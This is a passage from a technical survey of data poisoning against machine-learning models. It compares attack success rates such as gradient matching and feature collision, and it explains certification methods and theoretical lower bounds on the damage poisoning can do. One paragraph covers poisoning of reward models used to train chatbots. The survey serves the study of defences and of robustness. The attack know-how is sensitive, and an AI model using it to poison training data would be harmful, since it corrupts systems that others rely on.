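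Network training is also random, because the initial parameters and the order of the images are random and the learner often trains on randomly cropped or mirrored copies (data augmentation). Geiping and colleagues therefore tested each poisoned dataset on eight newly initialised networks, for ten randomly chosen targets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, they altered 1% of the training images. The attack succeeded every time against a ResNet-18 trained without augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time (standard error 12 points) against one trained with it. When the attack took augmentation into account, its success rate rose to 91%.

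They also uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains models on customers' data, and had it train five models. The wrong label became the top prediction in one of them. So whether the same attack on this service succeeds depends on the run.

Defining the attacker's objective as an average over random seeds gives each candidate attack a definite value. But measuring that average takes many training runs per candidate, and the result still applies only to one training procedure.

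In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) measured how much published success rates depend on the experimental setup. They recreated the setups of four earlier attacks, then changed one component at a time, running 100 trials per test. One of the four, feature collision, alters training images until the network's internal representation of them matches that of the target image. It succeeded 92% of the time in its original setup, but only 51% of the time against networks trained with a more common optimiser and data augmentation. The success rate of the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target's representation with those of poisoned images, fell from 88% to 19%. Just mirroring the target image cut feature collision's success rate to 7%.

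Schwarzschild and colleagues then compared six attacks under the same rules. The table gives success rates for three of them against networks trained from scratch. Bullseye Polytope is a later variant of the convex polytope attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.3% | 4% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | 26% | 32% |

The common rules also limited how far each image could change, so the training procedure alone does not explain the low numbers. Gradient matching is far ahead of Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 but behind it on TinyImageNet, so neither can be the optimal attack on both.

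### A convergence theorem for gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues support their attack with a theorem about the attacker's loss $L_{\text{adv}}$, the loss on the target image when it carries the wrong label. The attacker wants this loss to be low. Suppose the learner takes a training step of size $\alpha$ down the gradient of its own loss $L$, and the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. If $\gamma$ is the angle between the two gradients, the step changes $L_{\text{adv}}$ by at most

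$$-\alpha\,\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|\nabla L\|\cos\gamma \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2} M\alpha^2\,\|\nabla L\|^2 .$$

If the angle is below 90 degrees, the first term is negative, and for small enough steps it outweighs the second. Ordinary training then reduces the attacker's loss at every step, even though the learner has no information about that loss.

According to the theorem, the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ also shrinks to zero if the gradients stay aligned for all but finitely many steps. This claim needs stronger assumptions than those in the paper. Let the learner's loss be $\theta^2/2$ and the attacker's $(\theta+1)^2/2$, and start training at $\theta = 1$. Both gradients point the same way throughout, and with suitably small steps every stated condition holds. But training ends at $\theta = 0$, where the attacker's gradient is 1. The proof in effect relies on each step being as large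 as its bound allows, which would require ever larger steps near the end of training.

Geiping and colleagues identify the alignment condition as their strongest assumption. Their attack enforces alignment at one set of parameters, but the theorem requires it at nearly every set reached during training. They measured the average alignment while training a ResNet-18 and found that it stayed positive throughout with poisoned data and was negative with clean data. These measurements are good evidence for why the attack works but have no bearing on whether it is optimal, because the theorem covers training on a single poisoned dataset and includes no comparison with others. Some other choice of images might succeed more often or need fewer alterations.

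### What bilevel solvers prove

General-purpose solvers for bilevel problems also have convergence theorems, but these usually guarantee only that the solver approaches a stationary point. Solla and Royset review the assumptions behind these results in a paper revised in November 2026.

The oldest guarantees on running time require an inner problem that is strongly convex and has no constraints. Newer methods avoid second derivatives by replacing the inner problem with a penalty on any training loss above the minimum, but most of these also assume strong convexity. A few allow a non-convex inner problem, but they require the training loss to rise at a guaranteed rate around its global minimisers for every choice the outer problem allows, which in a poisoning attack means every permitted poisoned dataset. This condition is very hard to check for a neural network.

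Solla and Royset's own method needs only convexity, plus conditions near the point where the algorithm ends up. They add two small regularisers to the inner problem to make its solution unique, then shrink both to zero. Any limit of the stationary points they find is stationary for the original problem if the inner problem has enough curvature there. A weaker form of the result holds if all the inner minimisers near that point give the outer objective the same value. Neither condition holds in the two-parameter example with the added point at $x = 0$, because the loss is flat in $\theta_2$ and different minimisers give different test losses.

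Stationarity is a weak guarantee for an attacker even when every assumption holds. The ridge regression with one poisoned point satisfies the strictest of these assumptions, but a solver can still stop at $x = 0.5$, the worse of the problem's two local optima.

### Damage without a ceiling

Even when the learner's training procedure is fully specified, an attacker who avoided local optima would have no proof that the attack was optimal, because the hypergradient contains no information about attacks far from the current one.

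For convex learners, the upper bound on the damage can come from a method other than the attack. With 3% poison, the influence attack barely changed the test error on MNIST-1-7, as expected from the minimax bound. If an attack failed this way on a neural network, it would be unclear whether the network was robust or the attack was weak.

Weak attacks can make a network look more robust than it is, as results on a convolutional network trained on MNIST show. With 3% poison, the back-gradient attack of 2017, which relies on unrolled training, took 2,153 hours to generate its poison and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points. The min-max attack raised accuracy by 0.42 points. Total gradient descent ascent took 75 hours and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* concluded that networks were generally more robust than logistic regression, and that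 convolutional networks were the most robust. A year later, Gradient Canceling did several times as much damage to the convolutional network. It also damaged that network more than it damaged a plain three-layer network, reversing their order of robustness.

Attacks published in 2026 also lack a certificate of optimality. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) balance the damage an attack does against its risk of detection, for both linear regression and deep networks. Their attack got past existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one. They call their formulation optimal, but they compute the attack by following hypergradients from an initial set of points, which does not prove that the resulting attack is optimal.

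*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) attacks a world model, a learned simulator in which an agent practises before it acts. The attacker tries to make the agent learn a policy that earns little reward in the real environment, and the attacker's objective includes a penalty for making the simulator too unrealistic. Computing the hypergradient would require solving linear systems with second derivatives that take a lot of computation, so the attack uses BOME, a bilevel solver that needs only first derivatives. BOME reduces the computation but gives no bound on how much worse another attack could make the agent perform.

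The reachability threshold of Lu and colleagues applies to networks, but it only rules out particular target models and does not limit the damage from others. For some kinds of network training, limits on damage have been proved by analysing the learner rather than by improving the attack.

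## Bounding what poisoning can do to neural network training

If the learner fixes the initial parameters, the order of the data, the learning rate and the number of steps, training a neural network is a deterministic calculation that turns a dataset into a model, so each poisoned dataset does a definite amount of damage. Exact methods for bounding the result of training over every permitted dataset work only for tiny problems or idealised networks, and the methods for ordinary networks give looser bounds.

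### Training as a single programme

Sosnin and colleagues (2026) write the attacker's changes to the data, every gradient step and the final test as constraints of one optimisation problem. The exact formulation for logistic regression used the zero-gradient condition, so it assumed that training reaches its minimum. The new formulation doesn't need this assumption, because it describes the model after a given number of training steps.

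Each training point $i$ has a variable $s_i$ that is 1 if the attacker changes the point and 0 otherwise, and the $s_i$ may add up to at most the budget. If the attacker may shift each feature by up to $\epsilon$, the poisoned features $\tilde x_i$ satisfy

$$x_i - \epsilon s_i \le \tilde x_i \le x_i + \epsilon s_i ,$$

so a point with $s_i = 0$ keeps its clean features.

Neurons are harder to encode. Most networks pass each neuron's input $u$ through a function called a ReLU, which outputs $z = \max(0, u)$. No linear equation describes this function because it has a corner at zero. But if $u$ is known to lie between a negative number $L$ and a positive number $U$, one extra variable $a$, which must be 0 or 1, is enough:

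$$u \le z \le u - L(1-a), \qquad 0 \le z \le Ua .$$

When $a = 1$, the first pair of inequalities forces $z = u$, and when $a = 0$, the second pair forces $z = 0$. The solver cannot choose the wrong case, because the inequalities rule out $a = 1$ when $u$ is negative and $a = 0$ when $u$ is positive.

The hinge loss is a ReLU too, so the same constraints encode it, with a variable $h_i$ that is 1 when point $i$ has a positive loss. For a linear model with labels $-1$ and $+1$, a gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ on a batch $B$ of points is then

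$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} + \frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} h_i^{(t)}\,\tilde y_i\,\tilde x_i .$$

For example, suppose $\theta$ starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the batch has two points at $x = 1$, both labelled $+1$. Both have a positive loss, so the step gives $\theta = 0.25(\tilde y_1 + \tilde y_2)$, which is 0.5 on clean data and 0 if the attacker flips one label. (The paper uses labels of 0 and 1 and prints the derivative of the loss as $-2yh$, which would remove the influence of every point labelled 0. The correct expression is $-(2y-1)h$.)

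The next step multiplies the new parameters by the features, both of which may be unknown. These products and the binary variables make the problem a mixed-integer quadratically constrained programme. Another binary variable for each test point records the predicted class, and the objective counts the errors.

Any solution that satisfies all the constraints contains a permitted dataset and the model trained on it, so it is a working attack. Branch and bound also gives an upper bound, called the dual bound. This bound comes from relaxations that exclude no permitted attack, so it is a valid certificate even if the solver runs out of time.

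The size of the problem makes it difficult, because every neuron needs a new yes-or-no variable for each training point at each step. Ten neurons, 80 points and four passes through the data require 3,200 such variables. The relaxations are also loose if the ranges are wide. If a neuron's input $u$ lies between $-2$ and 3 and the solver temporarily allows $a = 0.4$, the neuron can output as much as 1.2 when $u = 0$.

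Sosnin and colleagues narrow the ranges by solving smaller problems first. When the attacker may substitute arbitrary points, they also represent the substitutes separately, so that clean points keep tight ranges. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, these changes lowered the upper bound faster but hardly improved the attacks. Strong attacks came quickly from a local search that swaps a few poisoned points for clean ones, retrains the model and passes any improvement to the solver.

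The formulation covers networks with ReLUs, but all the experiments use a single linear layer. On Iris, the attacker could replace eight of the 80 training points with any points from a bounded domain. On Diabetes, a regression dataset with 320 training points, the attacker could shift 50 labels by up to 0.5 each and aimed to keep the training loss high throughout the run. The optimal attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling. An analysis of only the minimum training loss could not find such an attack.

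On Halfmoons, the solver proved optimality within its one-hour limit for up to five label flips. The local search can prove it for up to about four by trying every combination, so branch and bound extended the proof very little. All these certificates hold for one random seed and one order of the data.

### Exact certificates for infinitely wide networks

The seed matters much less for very wide networks. As the layers of a suitably initialised network become infinitely wide, its training becomes equivalent to a kernel method, which makes predictions from a table of similarities between inputs. The relevant similarity is the neural tangent kernel,

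$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f(x_i),\, \nabla_\theta f(x_j)\rangle\big],$$

where $f$ is the network's output and the average is over random initial parameters. Two inputs are similar if changing the parameters affects their outputs in similar ways. If training minimises the hinge loss with a regulariser, the infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as an SVM with this kernel.

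*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) used this equivalence to certify networks against label flips. The kernel does not depend on the labels, so the attacker cannot change it. The SVM gives each labelled point a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and a constant $C$, and predicts the class of a test point $t$ from the sign of $\sum_i y_i \alpha_i Q_{ti}$. Flipping labels changes the $y_i$ directly and the $\alpha_i$ through training. Since training the SVM is a convex problem, its KKT conditions can replace the training problem.

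These conditions multiply unknown labels by unknown weights, but a label can only be $-1$ or $+1$, which allows an exact linear encoding. The product $z = y\alpha$ satisfies

$$-\alpha \le z \le \alpha, \qquad \alpha - C(1-y) \le z \le C(1+y) - \alpha .$$

At $y = 1$ the only solution is $z = \alpha$, and at $y = -1$ it is $z = -\alpha$. After similar replacements elsewhere, the attacker's problem is a mixed-integer linear programme with three binary variables per labelled point. One represents the label, and the other two determine whether the weight is at one of its limits. The solver minimises the margin in favour of the original prediction. If the minimum is positive, no permitted set of flips changes the prediction. Otherwise the solution is a set of flips that does. The earlier *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also uses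 the neural tangent kernel, for attacks on features, but its certificates are not exact.

Sabanayagam and colleagues tested their method on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using information from neighbouring nodes. On a two-class version of the dataset Cora-ML, the learner had only 20 labelled nodes, so an attacker with a 5% budget could flip one label. The most robust graph network was provably correct on 79.1% of test nodes whichever label the attacker flipped, compared with 22.7% for a plain network that ignored the graph.

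These figures assume that the attacker can choose different flips for each test node, but a real attacker has to choose one training set for all of them. The collective version of the certificate therefore maximises the number of predictions that a single set of flips can change. With four flips on Cora-ML, the separate certificates could not guarantee any prediction of any graph network, but the collective certificate guaranteed that more than 40% of predictions would stay the same for each architecture compared.

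The collective certificates also revealed a plateau. On Cora-ML, going from one flip to two reduced the share of predictions certain to survive by 25.6 percentage points for one architecture and 27.2 for another, while going from four to five reduced it by only 0.8 points for each. Most architectures had a similar plateau at intermediate budgets, although it was weaker on some datasets. Making the graph denser can produce a plateau, but the plain network sometimes has one too, so the graph cannot fully explain it. Sabanayagam and colleagues do not know the cause. Because the certificates are exact, the plateau is a real property of these infinitely wide networks, not a side effect of loose bounds.

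With 20 labels, trying every attack of up to six flips is feasible, although the paper describes this as infeasible beyond one or two. There are only about 60,000 such attacks, and refitting such a small SVM takes very little computation. The programme is more useful with more labels, but its running time can grow exponentially with their number.

The output of a real network whose narrowest layer has width $w$ differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. Without the constant, this bound is about 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and still about 0.014 for a width of a million. A certificate carries over to the real network only if the worst-case margin is larger than the difference in outputs. Similarly, an attack that barely changes the SVM's prediction may fail against the network.

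### When strong regularisation makes flips easy to count

Finding the fewest flips that change a prediction is hard in general. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that a version of the problem is NP-complete even for linear classifiers. But Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found a case that takes little more than sorting. If $C$ is so small that

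$$C \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le 1 \quad \text{for every training point } i,$$

then raising any weight always improves the SVM's training objective or leaves it unchanged, whatever the labels are. Every weight therefore ends up at $C$, and the prediction is simply the sign of $\sum_i y_i Q_{ti}$.

The attacker can then flip the largest contributions first, as with a single prediction of a ridge regression. Suppose five training points contribute 3, 2, 2, 1 and $-1$ to the winning class, for a total of 7. To make the total negative, the attacker has to flip points whose contributions sum to more than 3.5. The largest contribution is only 3, and the two largest sum to 5, so the minimum is two flips.

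With more than two classes, the method still gives exact certificates for a single model. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could guarantee some correct predictions against as many as 1,000 label flips. But the network they certified is far from a typical image classifier. It has one hidden layer with no nonlinear activation, so its output is linear in its inputs. Those inputs are features from another network that was trained without labels, so a label attack cannot affect them. A small $C$ also means strong regularisation, which makes the model more robust but may reduce its accuracy on clean data.

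### Boxes around every reachable model

Other methods certify networks of finite width by enclosing all the models that training could reach. The simplest enclosure is a box, which gives each parameter a lowest and a highest possible value. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, call their version Abstract Gradient Training. At the start of training, the box contains only the initial parameters. At each step, the method bounds the gradient over every model in the box and every permitted change to the current batch, then updates the box:

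$$[\theta^L,\, \theta^U] \;\leftarrow\; [\theta^L - \alpha g^U,\;\; \theta^U - \alpha g^L],$$

where $g^L$ and $g^U$ are the lowest and highest possible gradients. Every model that poisoned training can produce lies in the final box, so the worst model in the box gives an upper bound on damage. The worst model may be one that no permitted dataset produces.

The box can grow quickly, as in this example of estimating a mean. Suppose the attacker can place the mean $m$ of the training data anywhere from 0.38 to 0.42. The learner starts at $\theta = 0$ and moves halfway towards $m$ at each step, updating $\theta$ to $\theta - 0.5(\theta - m)$. After one step, $\theta$ is between 0.19 and 0.21. In the second step, the gradient $\theta - m$ is between $0.19 - 0.42 = -0.23$ and $0.21 - 0.38 = -0.17$, so the new box runs from $0.19 + 0.085 = 0.275$ to $0.21 + 0.115 = 0.325$.

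The true range is 0.285 to 0.315. To get its lower end, the box method combined an old estimate of 0.19 with a gradient that is possible only if the old estimate is 0.21. This mistake compounds:

| Steps | True width of the range | Width of the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.264 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 2.267 |

The true width levels off because the influence of earlier estimates fades during training. The box never shrinks, because each update adds the width of the gradient's range to the width of the old box.

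The way the method applies the attack budget loosens the bounds further. For each parameter, the method picks the points in the current batch whose poisoning would move that parameter most. It may pick different points for different parameters, and the full budget is available again in the next batch. With a budget of five points and four batches per pass, the bound therefore allows for at least 20 poisoned points. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that these bounds can become uninformative after a few steps, especially with more than two classes.

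The method works with ordinary gradient descent training and requires no ensemble. The one exception is that the learner must clip gradients if the attacker can insert arbitrary points. Clipping caps the influence of each point, and without it a single point could make the box infinitely wide.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that also allows tighter enclosures than a box. One is a polytope, which can express relationships between parameters. For example, it can require two parameters to be equal, whereas a box of width 0.1 would allow them to differ by up to 0.1. The tightest enclosures use mixed-integer constraints like those of the exact programme. Tighter enclosures take much more computation because they require solving optimisation problems during training. The guarantees still assume a fixed seed and a fixed order of the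 data.

### Exact steps with boxes in between

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), first circulated as BiCert, encodes each training step exactly but passes only a box of possible parameter values to the next. In the example of the mean, it treats the two occurrences of $\theta$ as the same number, so its boxes have the true widths in the table. With several parameters, it still loses the relationships between them after every step.

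Their own example has a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 2, and the output

$$-\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) .$$

The first term lies between $-4$ and 0 and the second between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic gives an output between $-4$ and 2. But $x_1 - x_2$ is never larger than $x_1 + x_2$, so the output can't be positive, and the exact range is $-4$ to 0.

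Lorenz and colleagues compared their method with FullCert, an earlier one that uses intervals throughout. The attacker could change every feature of every training point by a limited amount. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test points that the model is guaranteed to classify correctly.

| Dataset | Largest change to a feature | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Moons | 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.0% |
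| Two-Moons | 0.01 | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Iris, two classes | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
| Iris, two classes | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Breast Cancer | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
| Breast Cancer | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

On Two-Moons, Abstract Gradient Training certified 69.0% at the larger perturbation. Exact steps thus make little difference for small perturbations but a lot for larger ones. The Iris and Breast Cancer models are two-layer networks, so these results are evidence about real, if very small, neural networks. But Lorenz and colleagues do not report accuracy under an actual attack, so the fall from 94% to 51% on Breast Cancer could reflect a real vulnerability or loose bounds.

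Each step requires solving two optimisation problems per parameter, one for each end of its range. In the first two steps of one experiment, the solver explored four branches with a batch size of 10 and a perturbation of 0.01, but 174,552 with a batch size of 100 and a perturbation of 0.1. Lorenz and colleagues saw no runaway growth in these ranges in their experiments, but their theoretical argument for stability assumes a convex training loss, which neural networks do not have.

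The method can also handle errors that no attacker caused. In a survey of 714 adults over 50, some people did not answer the questions on mental health. Lorenz and colleagues let each missing answer take any valid value and proved that 98.6% of the model's test predictions would stay the same. When they allowed for people overstating their mental health by one level, the figure fell to 91.5%.

### Attackers who react to training

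An attacker who knows the seed, the data and their order can compute the whole training run in advance, so watching it gives no advantage. Watching can help if the clean data arrive at random. The duality bound of Bose and colleagues covers this case, and it limits the long-run average of the attacker's objective without tracking a box of possible parameter values.

For a linear classifier trained one point at a time with the hinge loss, Bose and colleagues use the regulariser to bound the parameters. Each update shrinks the parameters by a factor of $1 - \sigma\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the strength of the regulariser, and then adds a vector of length at most $\eta$. If the parameters start within a distance of $1/\sigma$ from zero, they stay within it, since $(1 - \sigma\eta)/\sigma + \eta = 1/\sigma$. Bose and colleagues then relax the remaining products with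 McCormick inequalities and solve a convex problem to obtain the bound.

They compared the bound with actual attacks on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images, poisoning 1 to 5% of the data. Two of the attacks used gradients to adjust each new point, and the third flipped labels. The loss under attack was always below the certified maximum, as a valid bound requires. All three attacks are simple heuristics, so the remaining gap does not measure how tight the bound is.

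Bose and colleagues also used the bound to choose learning rates and regularisers that make the learner more robust. They applied this to a linear model that uses features extracted by one language model to predict how helpful people will find another's answers. Developers use such reward models to train chatbots on user feedback, some of which may be malicious. The method does not cover the training of the language model itself.

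### Votes among separately trained models

The certificates that scale best come from replacing the learner with an ensemble of voting models, as Deep Partition Aggregation does. If the split of the data between the models does not depend on the labels, a flipped label affects only one model. Suppose the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$. Each changed vote can reduce the lead by two, so the prediction is safe against

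$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

flips if ties go to the current winner. If ties go to the runner-up, the lead in this formula has to be one vote smaller.

If the vote is eight to two and ties are broken in the winner's favour, the prediction survives any three flips. No stronger guarantee is possible from the votes alone, because a single flip could be enough to change a model's vote. The actual models may be far more robust. If changing any of the eight votes to the runner-up requires 20 flips, the attacker needs 80 flips to change the necessary four votes, so the prediction is safe against 79.

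Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute how many flips each model can withstand and combine the results. Choosing which votes to change so that the fewest flips close the winner's lead is a knapsack problem, which can be solved here in polynomial time. The voting models were infinitely wide networks with strong regularisation. On CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified test images were safe against 219 flips with 10 parts, compared with 173 with 1,000 parts. On MNIST, the figures were 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. With weak regularisation, using more parts improved the guarantee.

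The standard certificate was much looser than one that accounted for the models when there were few parts, but the two converged as the number of parts grew, because a model trained on very few points may indeed change its vote after one flip.

A certificate for the ensemble does not limit the damage to an ordinary network trained on the same data. When the CIFAR-10 training set is split into 1,000 parts, each network in the ensemble learns from 50 images, and a flipped label affects only one of them. In an ordinary network, the same label can influence every parameter, so an attack that provably fails against the ensemble may succeed against the ordinary network.

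An ensemble is not always more robust than a single model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a single regularised model and ensembles of the same kind of model on the MNIST digits 1 and 7. The single model's certified accuracy was still close to 80% at the number of flips where the best ensemble's reached zero.

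## Attacks proved effective against every learner

Each optimality proof so far concerns one learner with a known training procedure. Another kind of theorem shows that some attack succeeds whatever the learner does. Its proof does not depend on how the learner is trained, so it needs no convex loss and covers every method, including neural networks. However, it gives only a lower bound on the damage, usually for a data distribution chosen to be hard, and not the largest damage an attacker could do to a particular network on a particular dataset.

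### Two truths, one dataset

The oldest such result concerns malicious noise, a model that Valiant proposed in 1985. Each training example is genuine with probability $1-\eta$. Otherwise an adversary supplies it and may choose anything. The adversary knows the true rule, the data distribution and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can guarantee an error below

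$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta},$$

which is about 11.1% when $\eta$ is 10%.

The theorem requires that the set of possible rules contain two rules, A and B, such that only A accepts some input $u$, only B accepts some input $w$, both accept some input $v$, and both reject some input $x$. Almost any useful set of rules meets this condition. The learner can draw positive or negative examples, and it must reach the desired error on both kinds, with high probability, for every rule in the set and every distribution. The bound holds for any number of examples and any amount of computation.

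The adversary makes the two rules produce identical data. Take $\eta$ = 10%. If A is true, let $u$ make up 1/9 of the genuine positive examples and $v$ the other 8/9, while $w$ makes up 1/9 of the negative examples and $x$ the rest. If B is true, $u$ and $w$ trade places. When the adversary gets to supply a positive example, it sends $w$ if A is true and $u$ if B is true. The learner then receives positive examples with these probabilities:

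| Input | If A is true | If B is true |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 (genuine) | 0.1 (planted) |
| $v$ | 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 (genuine) | 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 (genuine) |
| $w$ | 0.1 (planted) | 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 (genuine) |

The same trick with $u$ and $w$ swapped makes the negative examples match. Whatever label the trained model gives $u$ is wrong under one of the rules, and that mistake alone misclassifies 1/9 of the positive or negative examples. So for at least one of the rules, the learner misses the target at least half the time. For other noise rates, the columns agree when the rare input's share $s$ satisfies $(1-\eta)s = \eta$, which gives the formula.

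More data doesn't help, because the two columns stay equal. Random errors are far less harmful. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy when labels flip at random, as long as the flip rate is bounded away from one half.

Learners that train only on positive examples are much more fragile. For rules that require certain yes-or-no features to have certain values, Kearns and Li prove that such a learner can tolerate only noise rates below the desired error divided by one less than the number of features. With 101 features, an adversary who supplies 0.1% of the examples can prevent any guarantee of an error below 10%.

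### How much of the floor comes from one common input

The 11.1% is exact for models that always give the same answer to the same input. Choosing the rule with the fewest training errors comes as close to it as one likes, given enough data. But a model that flips a coin on $u$ and $w$ is wrong on them only half the time under either rule, which costs 5.6% instead of 11.1%. (Kearns and Li remark that their results also hold for models that flip coins, but this one does not.)

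Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that learners can always reach half the old bound, $\frac12\cdot\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, with an amount of data proportional to the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the possible rules can label in every combination. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had shown in 1999 that nothing lower is possible, but with samples of practical size they reached only 6/7 of the old bound. Deterministic models need many examples to operate close to the old limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner needs on the order of $s/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$ examples, where $s$ is the desired error, $d$ is the VC dimension and $\Delta$ is how far the noise rate is below the limit.

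Blanc also shows that a randomised model can be made deterministic with about the same error, unless a single input makes up a noticeable share of the data. The 11.1% figure therefore depends on an input as common as $u$. For photographs or documents, which rarely repeat exactly, the relevant figure is closer to 5.6%, which also applies to ordinary deterministic networks.

An attacker who sees the clean data and picks which examples to corrupt can do more damage. The table gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee at $\eta$ = 10%, given enough data.

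| Attacker's power | Deterministic model | Randomised model |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a random 10% of examples | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Picks 10% of examples and replaces them | 20% | 15% |
| Picks 10% of examples and flips their labels | 20% | 10% |

The 15% falls to 10% if the learner also has a large enough sample of unlabelled inputs that it can trust.

### Turning a rare failure into a likely one

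A vanishing share of the data is enough for an attacker who wants something that already happens occasionally by chance. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, assume that the $m$ training examples are independent draws from one distribution with correct labels, and that the learner is deterministic. The bad outcome can be any property of the trained model, such as an error above 5% or a wrong answer on one chosen input. If clean data produces it with probability $\delta$, an attacker can raise that probability to at least $1-\gamma$ by replacing at most

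$$\sqrt{m\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\gamma}}$$

examples, and every replacement carries its correct label.

With 10,000 examples, replacing 303 is enough to raise the probability from 1% to 99%. With a million examples, it takes 3,034 replacements, so the share of the data replaced falls from 3% to 0.3%.

The proof uses concentration of measure: when data consists of many independent parts, most datasets lie close to any collection of datasets that is not too rare. Let $f$ be the smallest number of examples the attacker must replace to turn a given dataset into a bad one. Replacing one example changes $f$ by at most 1. By McDiarmid's inequality, $f$ then falls $t$ or more below its average with probability at most $e^{-2t^2/m}$. But $f$ is zero with probability $\delta$, so its average $a$ must satisfy

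$$\delta \le e^{-2a^2/m}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad a \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,m\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

With 10,000 examples, the average is at most 152. The same inequality limits how often $f$ is far above its average, which gives the full budget.

An attack that works against every learner must be able to change a number of examples that grows with the square root of the training set's size. Suppose half of all examples contain some harmless word, and training fails if at least 5,117 of the 10,000 training examples contain it. Without an attack, this happens about 1% of the time. To make training fail 99% of the time, the attacker must be ready to add the word to about 233 examples, not far below the 303 that are guaranteed to be enough.

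The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on $\delta$, the probability of the bad outcome on clean data. If $\delta$ is $e^{-100}$, the attack may need to replace more than 1,000 of 10,000 examples, and if $\delta$ is zero, there is no guarantee at all. The theorem is therefore consistent with proved limits on the error of robust learners, because such a learner can make a large error so improbable on clean data that a few hundred replacements are not enough to produce one.

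A neural network trained with a fixed seed counts as a deterministic learner. If the seed is random, the attacker has to define the bad outcome over all the models a dataset can produce, for instance that the model is wrong on a given input for more than half of the seeds.

The original theorem shows only that a damaging dataset exists nearby. The attacker must see the whole training set first and might need exponential time to find the replacements. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) gave a polynomial-time version that decides on each example as it arrives and needs no knowledge of the learner's inner workings. It replaces on the order of $\sqrt m$ examples, but requires the bad outcome to start with a probability that does not shrink as $m$ grows.

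*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) removed most of that restriction. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time if the bad outcome's starting probability is at least one over a polynomial in $m$, and its budget is within a constant factor of the best possible. The algorithm goes through the examples in order and estimates how much each one affects the chance of the bad outcome. Checking a candidate dataset requires training the learner on it, so a polynomial-time attack on a large network could still need an infeasible number of training runs.

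### Attackers who know the test input

In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who knows the test input, which the learner does not, and may replace a fraction $\eta$ of the training data. The learner's error is the probability that this attacker can make it wrong on a random test input. If some rule in the set of possible rules fits the data perfectly, the best achievable error is of order $\eta d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of that set.

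The dimension matters because the attacker can use the whole budget on one input. Suppose ten inputs each make up 0.1% of the data and have unrelated labels. An attacker who can replace slightly more than 0.1% of the examples can overwrite nearly every copy of whichever input will be tested, so the learner has to guess its label. The resulting error is about 0.5% with ten such inputs and about 5% with a hundred, for the same budget.

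Hanneke and colleagues obtain the upper bound by splitting the $n$ examples into about $7\eta n$ parts, training a model on each and taking a majority vote.

1. The attacker's $\eta n$ replacements can reach at most one part in seven.
2. To lose the vote, at least half of the models must be wrong, so at least 5/14 of them (a half minus a seventh) must be wrong without the attacker's help.
3. Each part has about $1/(7\eta)$ examples. With that many clean examples, a good learner has an error of order $7\eta d$.
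4. The share of test inputs on which 5/14 of the models fail unaided is therefore also of order $\eta d$.

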